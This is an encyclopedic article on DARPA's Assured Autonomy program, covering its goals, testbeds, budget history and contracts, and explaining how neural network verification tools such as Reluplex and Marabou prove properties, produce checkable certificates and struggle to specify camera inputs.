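# DARPA Assured Autonomy and Defense Funding of Neural Network Verification Tools

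## The assurance problem and the DARPA program

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, mostly at universities and companies. DARPA announced the program in August 2017, with Sandeep Neema as program manager. It aimed to provide safety guarantees for vehicles with machine-learned components. The program, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research funded much of the early work on software tools that prove properties of neural networks, including Marabou, NNV and Verisig.

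DARPA calls a machine-learned part a *learning-enabled component*. The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines it as a component whose behavior comes from knowledge it acquires and updates through a learning process. The definition is deliberately broad and covers image classifiers, control policies learned by trial and error, and learned models of how a vehicle moves. The component is usually a neural network.

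### Why conventional certification fails

Engineers who certify conventional safety-critical software start from written requirements and trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements. They then test the code against the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have run. A branch that no test has reached suggests a missing test or code without a purpose. After that, they test the complete system.

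*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the slides for DARPA's briefing to prospective bidders, uses two braking systems to show the limits of safety assurance. Engineers can assure the safety of manual brake-by-wire, in which the driver's pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes, but not that of an automated version that avoids collisions using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the vehicle's dynamics.

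Tracing requirements to code is the first step to fail for a neural network. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, much the same from one network to the next. The network's behavior depends on its weights, thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and no single weight can be matched to a requirement. Often there is no usable requirement either. Engineers train a network to recognize obstacles because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an obstacle. Neema wrote "Data is the specification!" in slides for *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a panel at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. The same slide dismissed classical notions of coverage as meaningless for such systems.

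A toy network makes the point about coverage concrete. Suppose it reads the distance *x* to an obstacle, from 0 to 10 meters, and outputs a brake command *b*, where 1 is full braking. Its *specification*, the exact statement of what it must do, is that *b* is at least 0.5 over the whole range. The network uses three copies of the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

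b(x) = 1 − 8 × [ReLU(x − 6.2) − 2 × ReLU(x − 6.3) + ReLU(x − 6.4)]

At 0 meters all three ReLUs output zero and the command is 1. At 10 meters all three are active, their contributions cancel, and the command is again 1. Those two tests achieve complete coverage, because they run every line of code and put every ReLU into both of its states. Testing at every half meter gives 21 passes. Yet at 6.3 meters the command drops to 0.2, and it violates the specification everywhere between about 6.26 and 6.34 meters.

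One approach from the self-driving car industry is to show that a vehicle has no more accidents per mile than a human driver, but accidents are so rare that a fair comparison would require an unaffordable amount of driving. DARPA (2017) estimated that it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and Neema's slides quoted a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials needed, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about improbable events with grave consequences.

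Neema also objected that existing safety standards assume a system does not learn or change after deployment. This objection is narrower, because it applies in full only to systems that keep learning in the field, and engineers can freeze a network's weights before release. Even if the weights are frozen, the network's surroundings keep changing and may drift away from its training data.

### What a proof adds

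*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. The toy network's ReLUs make it piecewise linear, so the graph of *b* consists of straight segments that meet at 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 meters. Each segment has its lowest value at one of its ends, so evaluating the network at 0, 6.2, 6.3, 6.4 and 10 meters is enough to prove or disprove the property for every distance from 0 to 10. These evaluations reveal the fault at 6.3. If the engineers retrain the network and the 8 in the formula becomes a 3, the lowest command is 0.7, and the same five evaluations prove the property. The faulty network and the repaired one both pass the 21 tests.

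Verification is hard to scale because a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. With a few hundred ReLUs, no computer can check them one at a time.

Many tools save effort by calculating with bounds. In the repaired toy network, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 3.8 over the whole input range, the second between 0 and 3.7, and the third between 0 and 3.6. Combining their worst cases as if the three were independent gives a range of −21.2 to 23.2 for the brake command, when its true range is 0.7 to 1. The wider range is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible value and may contain impossible ones too. If the whole set were above 0.5, the property would be proved. Because it isn't, the tool either raises a false alarm or splits the input range into smaller pieces and tries again. Over-approximation can cause false alarms, but it preserves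 *soundness*, which means that the tool never reports a false property as proved.

The braking specification is an *open-loop property*, a claim about a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, with no model of the vehicle. A passenger cares more about a *closed-loop property*, a claim about how the vehicle behaves over time when the network controls it, such as "the car always stops short of the obstacle". Either property can hold without the other. A car moving at 10 meters per second crosses the faulty stretch in less than a hundredth of a second and may well still stop in time. Conversely, a car whose network always brakes at 0.5 or harder can still hit the obstacle on a wet road. To prove a closed-loop property, a tool has to combine the network with the vehicle's equations of motion and compute the *reachable set*, all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting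 states. In practice, it computes an over-approximation of that set.

None of this supplies a missing specification. The toy network's input is a distance, which is easy to reason about. If the input were camera images, the engineers would again be unable to write a formula for which inputs the property should cover.

### The program as announced

DARPA briefed bidders on August 15, 2017 and announced the program publicly the next day. It issued the formal solicitation, HR001117S0045, on August 18. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists October 19 as the deadline for proposals.

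The program was organized around *continual assurance*. Under DARPA's definition, engineers establish a system's safety and functional correctness "provisionally at design time", then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgment in operation as the system and its environment change. Neema's slides are slightly inconsistent about how strong the result should be. The stated goal was to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments", but a footnote on the same slide defines assurance as a declaration meant to give confidence, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

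The mechanism starts from the *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a conventional system, the evidence is complete before deployment. For a learning-enabled system, Neema proposed to admit "conditional evidence", which counts only while certain assumptions hold. A proof about a steering network might assume that the camera images resemble the training data. Monitors on the vehicle check this assumption as it drives. If the assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the assurance case, and the vehicle needs a safe way to respond. One way is *run-time assurance*, in which monitors check an unproved component and switch control to a simpler, trusted fallback when safety is at risk.

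Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for Assurance (TA1) covered verification and testing before deployment: scalable proof methods, simulations that push a system into behavior its designers did not expect, and automatic generation of monitors. The neural network verification tools belong here.
- Assurance Monitoring and Control (TA2) covered learning algorithms that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce hard constraints or detect when operating conditions have moved away from the training data.
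- Dynamic Assurance (TA3) was to give assurance cases a formal meaning, so that a computer could re-evaluate one during operation.
- Integration and Experimentation Platform (TA4) was to supply *testbeds*, the vehicles and simulators on which the other teams tried out their methods, along with unclassified challenge problems.

DARPA planned three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Neema also showed bidders what progress might look like in numbers:

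| Measure | State in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that the tools can analyze | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of monitors | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in an assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
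| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension here is one of the variables that describe the system's state, such as a position, a speed or a heading. The most ambitious target, in the last row, would cut the physical trials for a system to between 10 and 100. Neema marked the table as an illustration, not as contract terms, and asked bidders to propose metrics suited to their own methods, so missing one of these targets would not by itself amount to failure. The figures are still the clearest record of what DARPA hoped for. Five years later, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's solicitation for a successor program, summed up the results of Assured Autonomy. It listed verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and an assurance case framework, but gave no figures for them.

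DARPA also promised to release the results as publicly available tools for commercial and defense use. By August 2021 the tools were on a web portal, which Barve (2021) described as an "access-managed web interface" with documentation, video demonstrations and worked examples. At least the hosted versions therefore required an account. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has eight entries under formal verification and only one or two each under simulation and testing, confidence monitoring, recovery, and assurance cases. DARPA planned a second release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*. That would have been a step toward *transition*, the Pentagon's word for the adoption of research results by a military service, an acquisition program or industry.

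### Who worked with whom

The 2017 slides expected two testbeds and used an autonomous surface ship as the example, with its first physical demonstration in Phase 3. The program that took shape had three testbeds, none of them a ship, and teams were already running physical vehicles in Phase 1. An evaluation lead ran each testbed and set its problems, and one or more technology teams brought their tools to it. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the pairings in Phase 1:

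| Domain | Evaluation lead | Technology teams | Problem in Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. | Taxiing along a centerline and avoiding obstacles on the runway |
| Land | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Driving a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspecting infrastructure on the seafloor without a prior map |

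Boeing's equipment included a modified Cessna as well as software testbeds that never left the ground, as Neema told Inside Defense.

The table leaves out several contributors. Neema's slides for the 2021 panel list Stanford University (alongside Collins) and Imperial College among the teams working on formal verification, and the company Galois among those working on monitors and recovery. Marabou came from Stanford, NNV from Vanderbilt and Verisig from the University of Pennsylvania.

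The bidding rules barred an organization that won a testbed award from working on the other three technical areas. This separation affects how far the vehicle tests can be trusted, because a team that tests its own tool could choose easy tests. The separation appears to have held for Boeing and Northrop Grumman. It looks weaker for the ground testbed, because the 2021 slides list HRL both among the formal verification teams and, with the Army center, as the provider of that testbed.

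### When the program ran

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017, but research under the program did not start until the following spring. Vanderbilt's contract began on April 26, 2018, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, and HRL's on May 1, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*. The dates often given for the program, 2017 to 2021, start from the announcement.

Eighteen months from those dates is late October 2019. DARPA gave no exact end date for Phase 1 but wrote on January 29, 2020 that it had "recently concluded", so it ended in late 2019 or January 2020. The two remaining phases would have taken the program to late April 2022. AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* reported a matching original completion date of April 26, 2022 for the Vanderbilt and Rockwell Collins contracts. The 2021 date may come from counting the planned 48 months from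 the announcement instead of from the first contracts.

The work ran past its planned end. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still listed the program on May 9, 2022, in *Assured Autonomy* (2022), now with William Martin as project lead. By June, Neema was managing the successor program, ANSR, as DARPA (2022) reported, and the ANSR solicitation of June 1 described Assured Autonomy as "ongoing". Research under the program therefore ran from April 2018 until at least June 2022. DARPA's program page gives no closing date. Contract records show that the government extended Vanderbilt's contract to August 30, 2024 and HRL's to September 30, 2024, but these dates do not establish when the program ended, because an extension can cover follow-on work after the main effort is over.

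## Who paid for the tools

DARPA budgeted $33.2 million for Assured Autonomy in the program's first two fiscal years and asked Congress for another $25.6 million for the third. The money covered the whole program, including testbeds, monitors and assurance cases, and DARPA did not list a separate amount for the verification tools in its budget entries. Several of the tools also had other sponsors, some of them civilian, and Marabou's direct predecessor predates the program.

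### The budget line

The Pentagon sorts its research money by how close the work is to a usable product. The Congressional Research Service (2021) lists eight categories, starting with basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3). Assured Autonomy was applied research. Its money came from a program element, or budget line, called Information & Communications Technology. It shared a project within that element with Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and machine translation.

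DARPA justifies each program to Congress in a yearly exhibit. The figures for Assured Autonomy come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), dated that February, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), dated that March:

| Fiscal year | February 2018 exhibit | March 2019 exhibit | Status in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | nothing | not covered | over |
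| 2018 | $14.700 million | $15.700 million | over |
| 2019 | $18.020 million (request) | $17.520 million | under way |
| 2020 | not covered | $25.550 million | request |

The $15.7 million for fiscal 2018 is the firmest of these figures because that fiscal year, which ran from October 1, 2017 to September 30, 2018, had ended by the time of the second exhibit. All of the amounts are authority to commit money rather than records of cash paid out, and payments follow as the teams do the work. The first contracts started only five months before fiscal 2018 ended, so some of that year's money probably paid for work in 2019.

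The 2020 request was 46% above the 2019 figure. DARPA attributed the increase to faster development and to tests on several autonomous platforms. Its plans for 2020 included scalable methods for formal verification, new monitors, and trials on platforms of interest to the Pentagon. However, the plans don't reliably show what the money bought in a given year. Neither exhibit mentions verification tools in its plans for fiscal 2019, yet the papers on Marabou and Verisig both came out in 2019.

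Congress did not fully fund DARPA's 2020 request of $442.6 million for the program element. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* gives an actual total of $416.9 million. DARPA does not spread cuts evenly, so Assured Autonomy may not have received the roughly $24.1 million that a proportional cut would have left it. In fiscal 2018, for example, the program element lost $13.2 million to the government's research programs for small businesses. The project that contained Assured Autonomy shrank by $12.9 million, mostly through cuts to machine translation, while Assured Autonomy gained $1 million.

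The final amount for 2020 and the amounts for 2021 and 2022 therefore remain unknown. They should be recoverable, because each exhibit restates the figures for the two preceding years. The final 2020 figure should be in the budget book for fiscal 2022, and the final 2021 figure in the book for fiscal 2023. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021) lists a DARPA volume in the same series, and C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies* reported the release of DARPA's detailed 2023 plan, so both books exist. HigherGov's totals for the program element, $405.8 million in 2021 and $463.8 million in 2022, are too broad to supply the missing amounts.

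A reasonable guess for the program's total funding is between $60 million and $110 million, and the verification tools account for only part of that. The three known figures add up to $58.8 million if DARPA received its full 2020 request. Two more years at the 2020 level would bring the total to about $110 million, but it was probably lower because funding for DARPA programs usually shrinks as they finish. Funding for the machine translation program in the same project fell from $19.2 million in 2018 to $9.1 million in 2019, and the request for 2020 was $4.0 million.

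Assured Autonomy was a modest program by DARPA's standards. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a 2021 Congressional Research Service report, puts the agency's total funding at $3.50 billion for fiscal year 2021. The 2020 request for Assured Autonomy equals about 0.7% of that. The request for XAI was almost the same size, at $26.1 million.

### Where the first money came from

DARPA started Assured Autonomy with money it had already planned to spend on other AI research. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (May 2017) lists a fiscal 2018 request of $82.108 million for the budget project that later included Assured Autonomy, all of it for four other programs. By February 2018, the project's total for that year was unchanged, but it included $14.7 million for Assured Autonomy.

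The other programs must have lost the same amount in total. XAI's funding fell by $5.4 million and machine translation's by $2.9 million. The remaining $6.4 million came from the rest of the project. The May exhibit had listed only two programs there, one for text analysis and one for interpreting conflicting evidence, and the second kept its full amount. Both sets of figures were plans, because Congress had not yet passed a full-year budget for 2018.

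The research plans moved too. In May 2017, DARPA intended XAI to combine artificial intelligence with robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models, so that systems would operate predictably in "uncertain and adversarial environments". By February 2018, DARPA had dropped this item from the XAI plans and described Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of XAI. At first, then, the program redirected DARPA's applied AI budget toward safety guarantees without enlarging it.

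### Contracts and grants

DARPA funded the program, but the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) acted as its contracting agent. AFRL's contracting officers signed and administered the agreements with the research teams. DARPA uses the contracting staff of the military services for much of its work.

Vanderbilt worked on NNV under contract FA8750-18-C-0089. The first block of the number identifies AFRL's contracting office in Rome, New York, 18 is the fiscal year of the award, C marks a contract, and the last block is a serial number. HRL's contract for the ground vehicle work, FA8750-18-C-0092, has the same form. When a paper acknowledges both AFRL and DARPA under one such number, it is usually referring to the same money, so counting them as separate funders would overstate the support.

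The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) award research money from their own budgets, although AFOSR is part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFOSR award numbers begin with FA9550 and ONR award numbers with N00014. In both, a grant has a 1 where a contract has a C.

Under a contract, the government buys specified work, and the team must deliver software, reports and demonstrations by agreed dates. A grant supports research that a professor proposed. It typically pays for graduate students and some of the professor's time, and the expected results are papers. These grants are usually smaller than DARPA contracts and closer to basic research. They suit inventing a new way to compute a reachable set, while a contract is better suited to turning that method into a tool that an aircraft company can run.

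No reliable total exists for what all these offices spent on verifying neural networks, because the grants are part of much larger budget lines and the categories overlap. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a Georgetown University study, found that estimates of military spending on AI research depend on the definitions and measures used. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related science and technology also counted as autonomy research, but less than a third of the autonomy money was related to AI. Verification of a learned controller belongs to both categories, so an analyst could easily count it twice or, with a narrow definition, miss it.

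### Did defense money create the field?

Research on neural network verification began before Assured Autonomy, so that program, at least, cannot have started the field. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, at the University of Genoa, published a method for verifying small neural networks in 2010, seven years before DARPA announced the program. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues at Oxford released a verification method for image classifiers in 2016. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford released Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, in February 2017, six months before the announcement and more than a year before the first contracts.

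Reluplex also credits civilian and commercial sponsors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Intel. The FAA had a direct interest in the work because the networks that Katz and colleagues verified were prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

Defense money is much more prominent in the next group of papers. The paper that introduced Marabou in 2019 credits DARPA, the FAA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Intel and other companies. VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit for testing systems that contain learned components in simulation, appeared the same year with support from NSF and DARPA. The military share of funding looks largest for tools that analyze a network together with the vehicle it steers. The original Verisig paper credits AFRL and DARPA, and the 2020 paper on NNV credits DARPA and AFOSR.

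Acknowledgements like these show that a sponsor supported the work, but they rarely give an amount or show whether the sponsor paid for the central idea or a student's summer. Researchers also tend to list every active award that paid any of them, so a long list can make a minor sponsor look like a major one. Even complete amounts would not show what the same people would have done without the money. The Stanford group already had a working solver and two sponsors before DARPA's contracts began, so its work would very likely have continued in some form. The case that DARPA made the difference is stronger for Verisig, whose first paper came out after the contracts had started, though its authors might have found another sponsor.

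Defense money probably helped turn an existing research topic into maintained tools and focused more of it on vehicles. DARPA required its teams to try their methods on the program's testbeds, which included a modified Cessna. Ordinary research grants seldom require this, and a university group would have had trouble getting access to such an aircraft by itself. Verification research also continued outside the program. In 2018, a group at ETH Zurich published AI2, which computes over-approximations of a network's outputs and became the first of another influential family of tools.

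## Proofs about a network on its own

Reluplex and its successor Marabou try to prove an open-loop property by searching for an input that violates it. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the stated set.

### From a property to a query

The search starts from a *query* with three parts: the input set, the network's equations and the negation of the property. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

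h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(2x)

y = 2 × h1 − h2

To prove that y never exceeds 0.5, the tool looks for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. (The exact negation is y > 0.5, but the basic method needs a range that includes its endpoint, and ruling out 0.5 as well makes the proof slightly stronger.) Any solution with y above 0.5 is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the query is *unsatisfiable*, which proves the property.

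y is always 0, because ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x). A verification tool normally has no rule for detecting this cancellation, so it calculates bounds on y. Those bounds depend on how much information about x the calculation keeps.

Interval bounds ignore the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the bounds allow y to be as large as 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. In fact y can't reach 2, because x would have to be 1 for the first ReLU and zero or negative for the second.

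A *linear relaxation* does better by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. For the first ReLU, the triangle contains the points where h1 is at least 0, at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. For the second, h2 is at least 0, at least 2x and at most x + 1. Both triangles use the same x, so the largest possible y is (x + 1) minus the larger of 0 and 2x. This peaks at 1, when x = 0, h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0. But h1 is actually 0 when x = 0, so this is a false alarm.

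Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x is zero or positive, h1 = x and h2 = 2x, so y = 0. If x is zero or negative, both ReLUs output 0 and y is again 0. The bound is now exact, but the tool must solve two problems instead of one.

### How Reluplex searches

Splitting on every ReLU would be infeasible for a large network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones splitting for as long as possible by extending the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities.

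The simplex method keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm brings these variables back within bounds one at a time, rewriting the equations when it has to change a variable that the others define. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to correct it. In the second case, the linear constraints have no solution.

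ReLUs are not linear, so the plain simplex method can't handle them. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value. It corrects these mismatches only after it has brought all the values within bounds.

In the example, one possible run starts with every variable at 0. The output y is then too small, so the tool raises it to 0.5 by raising h1 to 0.25. Now h1 no longer matches its input, which is still 0. Raising x to 0.25 repairs the first ReLU but raises the second one's input to 0.5 while h2 is still 0. Setting h2 to 0.5 repairs that ReLU but brings y back to 0, and the cycle starts again. Each round raises x by 0.25 until it reaches its upper limit of 1.

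Repairs like these can find a counterexample without any splitting, but if none exists, they can continue without reaching an answer. Reluplex therefore splits the query after five repairs to the same ReLU. In one branch the ReLU is *active*, meaning its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the other it is *inactive*, meaning its input is at most 0 and its output is 0.

*Bound tightening* then limits further splits. If the first ReLU in the example is active, x is at least 0. The second ReLU's input, 2x, is then also at least 0, so that ReLU must be active. The branch is now linear, and its equations make y equal to 0, which contradicts the requirement that y be at least 0.5. The inactive branch leads to the same contradiction, so the tool examines two cases instead of four. In the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, splitting on about a tenth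 of the 300 ReLUs often fixed the states of all the rest.

Reluplex can also undo several splits at once. If it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits but the fifth one caused the contradiction, it goes straight back to the fifth.

With exact arithmetic and a suitable strategy for choosing its steps, the search always ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists, but it may take too long to be practical.

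### Why the problem is NP-complete

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The question "does this network violate the property?" is in NP because a counterexample is such evidence. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

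Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In the translation, each letter becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

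1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

For each clause, the network computes a result that is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. It then adds up the results for all *n* clauses. The sum can reach *n* only if the original 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The published proof has gaps, but they can be closed. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction has to force each input close to 0 or 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues added to do this also accepts 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 would work, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it within that range. Some theorists call the verification problem *reachability*. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies another missing step, a limit on how many digits a counterexample can need. *Reachability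 Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer and simple specifications.

Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. But NP-completeness doesn't limit the size of network that can be verified or make any particular network hard to verify. In practice, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs could still be either active or inactive after bound tightening, so a small network with a wide input set can be harder to verify than a large one with a narrow set. Engineers can often get an answer by shrinking the input set, but the proof then covers fewer inputs.

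### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. At first it handled only ReLUs and the maximum function. By version 2.0, it supported more than ten kinds of nonlinear function (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024).

Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are smooth curves, so no finite number of splits can make them linear. Marabou handles the sigmoid and a similar curve, tanh, by *abstraction*, which means enclosing the curve between straight lines and solving the simpler problem. If the solution doesn't lie on the real curve, Marabou tightens the lines around that point and tries again.

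Version 2.0 also changed the search. Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time, as in the example where each repair undid the previous one. The new default procedure, DeepSoI, measures the total disagreement across all the ReLUs and tries to reduce it to zero. If it gets stuck, it splits on the ReLU that affects the total most. Before each round of searching, Marabou also passes bounds through the network layer by layer, which can determine whether many ReLUs are active or inactive before the search begins.

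Marabou can run in parallel in two ways. The first divides the query into smaller ones, either by cutting up the input ranges or by splitting on ReLUs. By default, Marabou cuts the input ranges only if the network has ten inputs or fewer, because the number of pieces multiplies with each extra input. The second gives every processor the same query with a different random seed and takes the first answer.

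Marabou is still in use. Isac taught it at a workshop in July 2026 (*Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, 2026), and users can install it with a single command.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the tools can be wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 rewrites of its equations, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

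Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). The certificate is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split the query. Each branch ends in a list of weights that combine a set of linear equations into a single equation that is plainly impossible within the given bounds. Farkas' lemma, a classical result, guarantees that such weights exist whenever the equations have no solution within those bounds.

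In the example, the branch where x is at least 0 has three equations:

2 × h1 − h2 − y = 0

x − h1 = 0

h2 − 2x = 0

Multiplying the three equations by 1, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives −y = 0, which cannot hold because the query requires y to be at least 0.5. In the other branch, both ReLUs output 0 and the first equation alone gives a contradiction. The checker also confirms that the two branches cover every x. The third equation depends on the earlier deduction that the second ReLU is active, so the certificate stores that deduction as a lemma with its own justification.

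Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 unsatisfiable queries about the collision-avoidance networks. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million branch ends in the certificates. A slower solver with exact arithmetic confirmed that all 77 cases were unsatisfiable, so Marabou's answers were right even where its certificates were faulty. Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average.

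Certificates can be very large. A counterexample is always short, but a proof that none exists may need a branch for every case the tool examined. A method that always gave short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in computer science. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, removed lemmas that the final contradiction doesn't need. Their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark.

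The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a checker with exact arithmetic and formally proved that it applies Farkas' lemma correctly. They left a proof of the whole checker for future work. On 90 queries from a robot navigation benchmark, their checker took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the built-in one.

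PICID, a newer tool built on Marabou, translates certificates into a standard format that an existing, independent checker can read. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reported in *PICID* that more than 99% of the tool's certificates passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the steps that could have caused it were marked in the certificate. This result is stronger evidence for certificates than the 2022 test, in which all the answers were right. The independent checker uses exact arithmetic, but nobody has formally verified it.

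PICID also uses its certificates to speed up the search. The weights at the end of a failed branch show which earlier choices caused the contradiction, so the tool can skip every other branch that combines the same choices. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends this idea by reusing conflicts that Marabou found in one query to speed up related queries.

Marabou simplifies the query before the search starts, and neither its certificates nor PICID's cover this step, a gap that has remained since 2022. An error in the simplification could produce a valid certificate for the wrong query.

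### What a proof takes for granted

Even a correct certificate proves only that a mathematical model of the network has the stated property. The model normally uses exact arithmetic, while a vehicle's computer rounds its results. Engineers can include some of this rounding in the verification query. Wu and colleagues cite work that used Marabou to verify networks that use integer arithmetic, which are common on small devices.

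The next premise is that the written property is the right one. Katz and colleagues tested the claim that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the networks. The behavior later turned out to be acceptable because the networks were designed to favor repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. A common language for writing properties doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0, which gives every query a precise meaning, but engineers still have to choose the query.

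Proving separate properties may also not be enough to prove safety. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried to verify a complete avoidance policy in a simplified game between two aircraft. They first worked out the *critical* states, in which the aircraft can escape only if it responds correctly at once. A network that responds correctly in every critical state avoids all collisions, so here a set of open-loop properties establishes a closed-loop one.

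They trained a small network for the game and divided the critical states into about 185,000 cells. The solver proved only 21,400 of them safe and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. In random simulations, 9.9% of encounters ever reached a critical cell, so ordinary testing would rarely have triggered the faulty responses. The method worked because the game was simple enough for the team to derive the full specification. Real encounters are much harder to specify completely.

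Finally, a proof covers only the stated input set. For collision avoidance, that set is a list of ranges for distances, angles and speeds, and an engineer can judge whether the ranges are wide enough. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent list for the images a camera might produce.

### Specifying images of a runway

A color picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) used a picture of this size to show the scale of the problem. Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the toy network's input set is infinite and two inequalities describe it. But researchers lack a set of inequalities that includes every image of a runway and excludes everything else. Almost all possible pictures are meaningless noise,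 and a proof that had to cover them would fail or establish nothing useful. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still reported no established way to model the range of images that a system might encounter.

One reply is to verify small regions around known examples. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed grouping nearby training examples that share a label, then using a tool such as Reluplex to prove that the network gives that label throughout each region. The proofs provide the kind of conditional evidence DARPA wanted, and monitors on the vehicle detect inputs outside the proved regions. The method worked on the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs each. It is less promising for cameras, because two photographs of the same runway taken an hour apart can differ in nearly every pixel. A new image will probably fall outside every region, so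 the monitor would reject much of the camera's input.

Another option is to describe specific changes to an image. Uniform haze and brightness changes have simple formulas, and Marabou can verify that a classifier's answer stays the same as they vary. This gives a useful guarantee about haze on the images tested, but not about a different runway or a parked truck.

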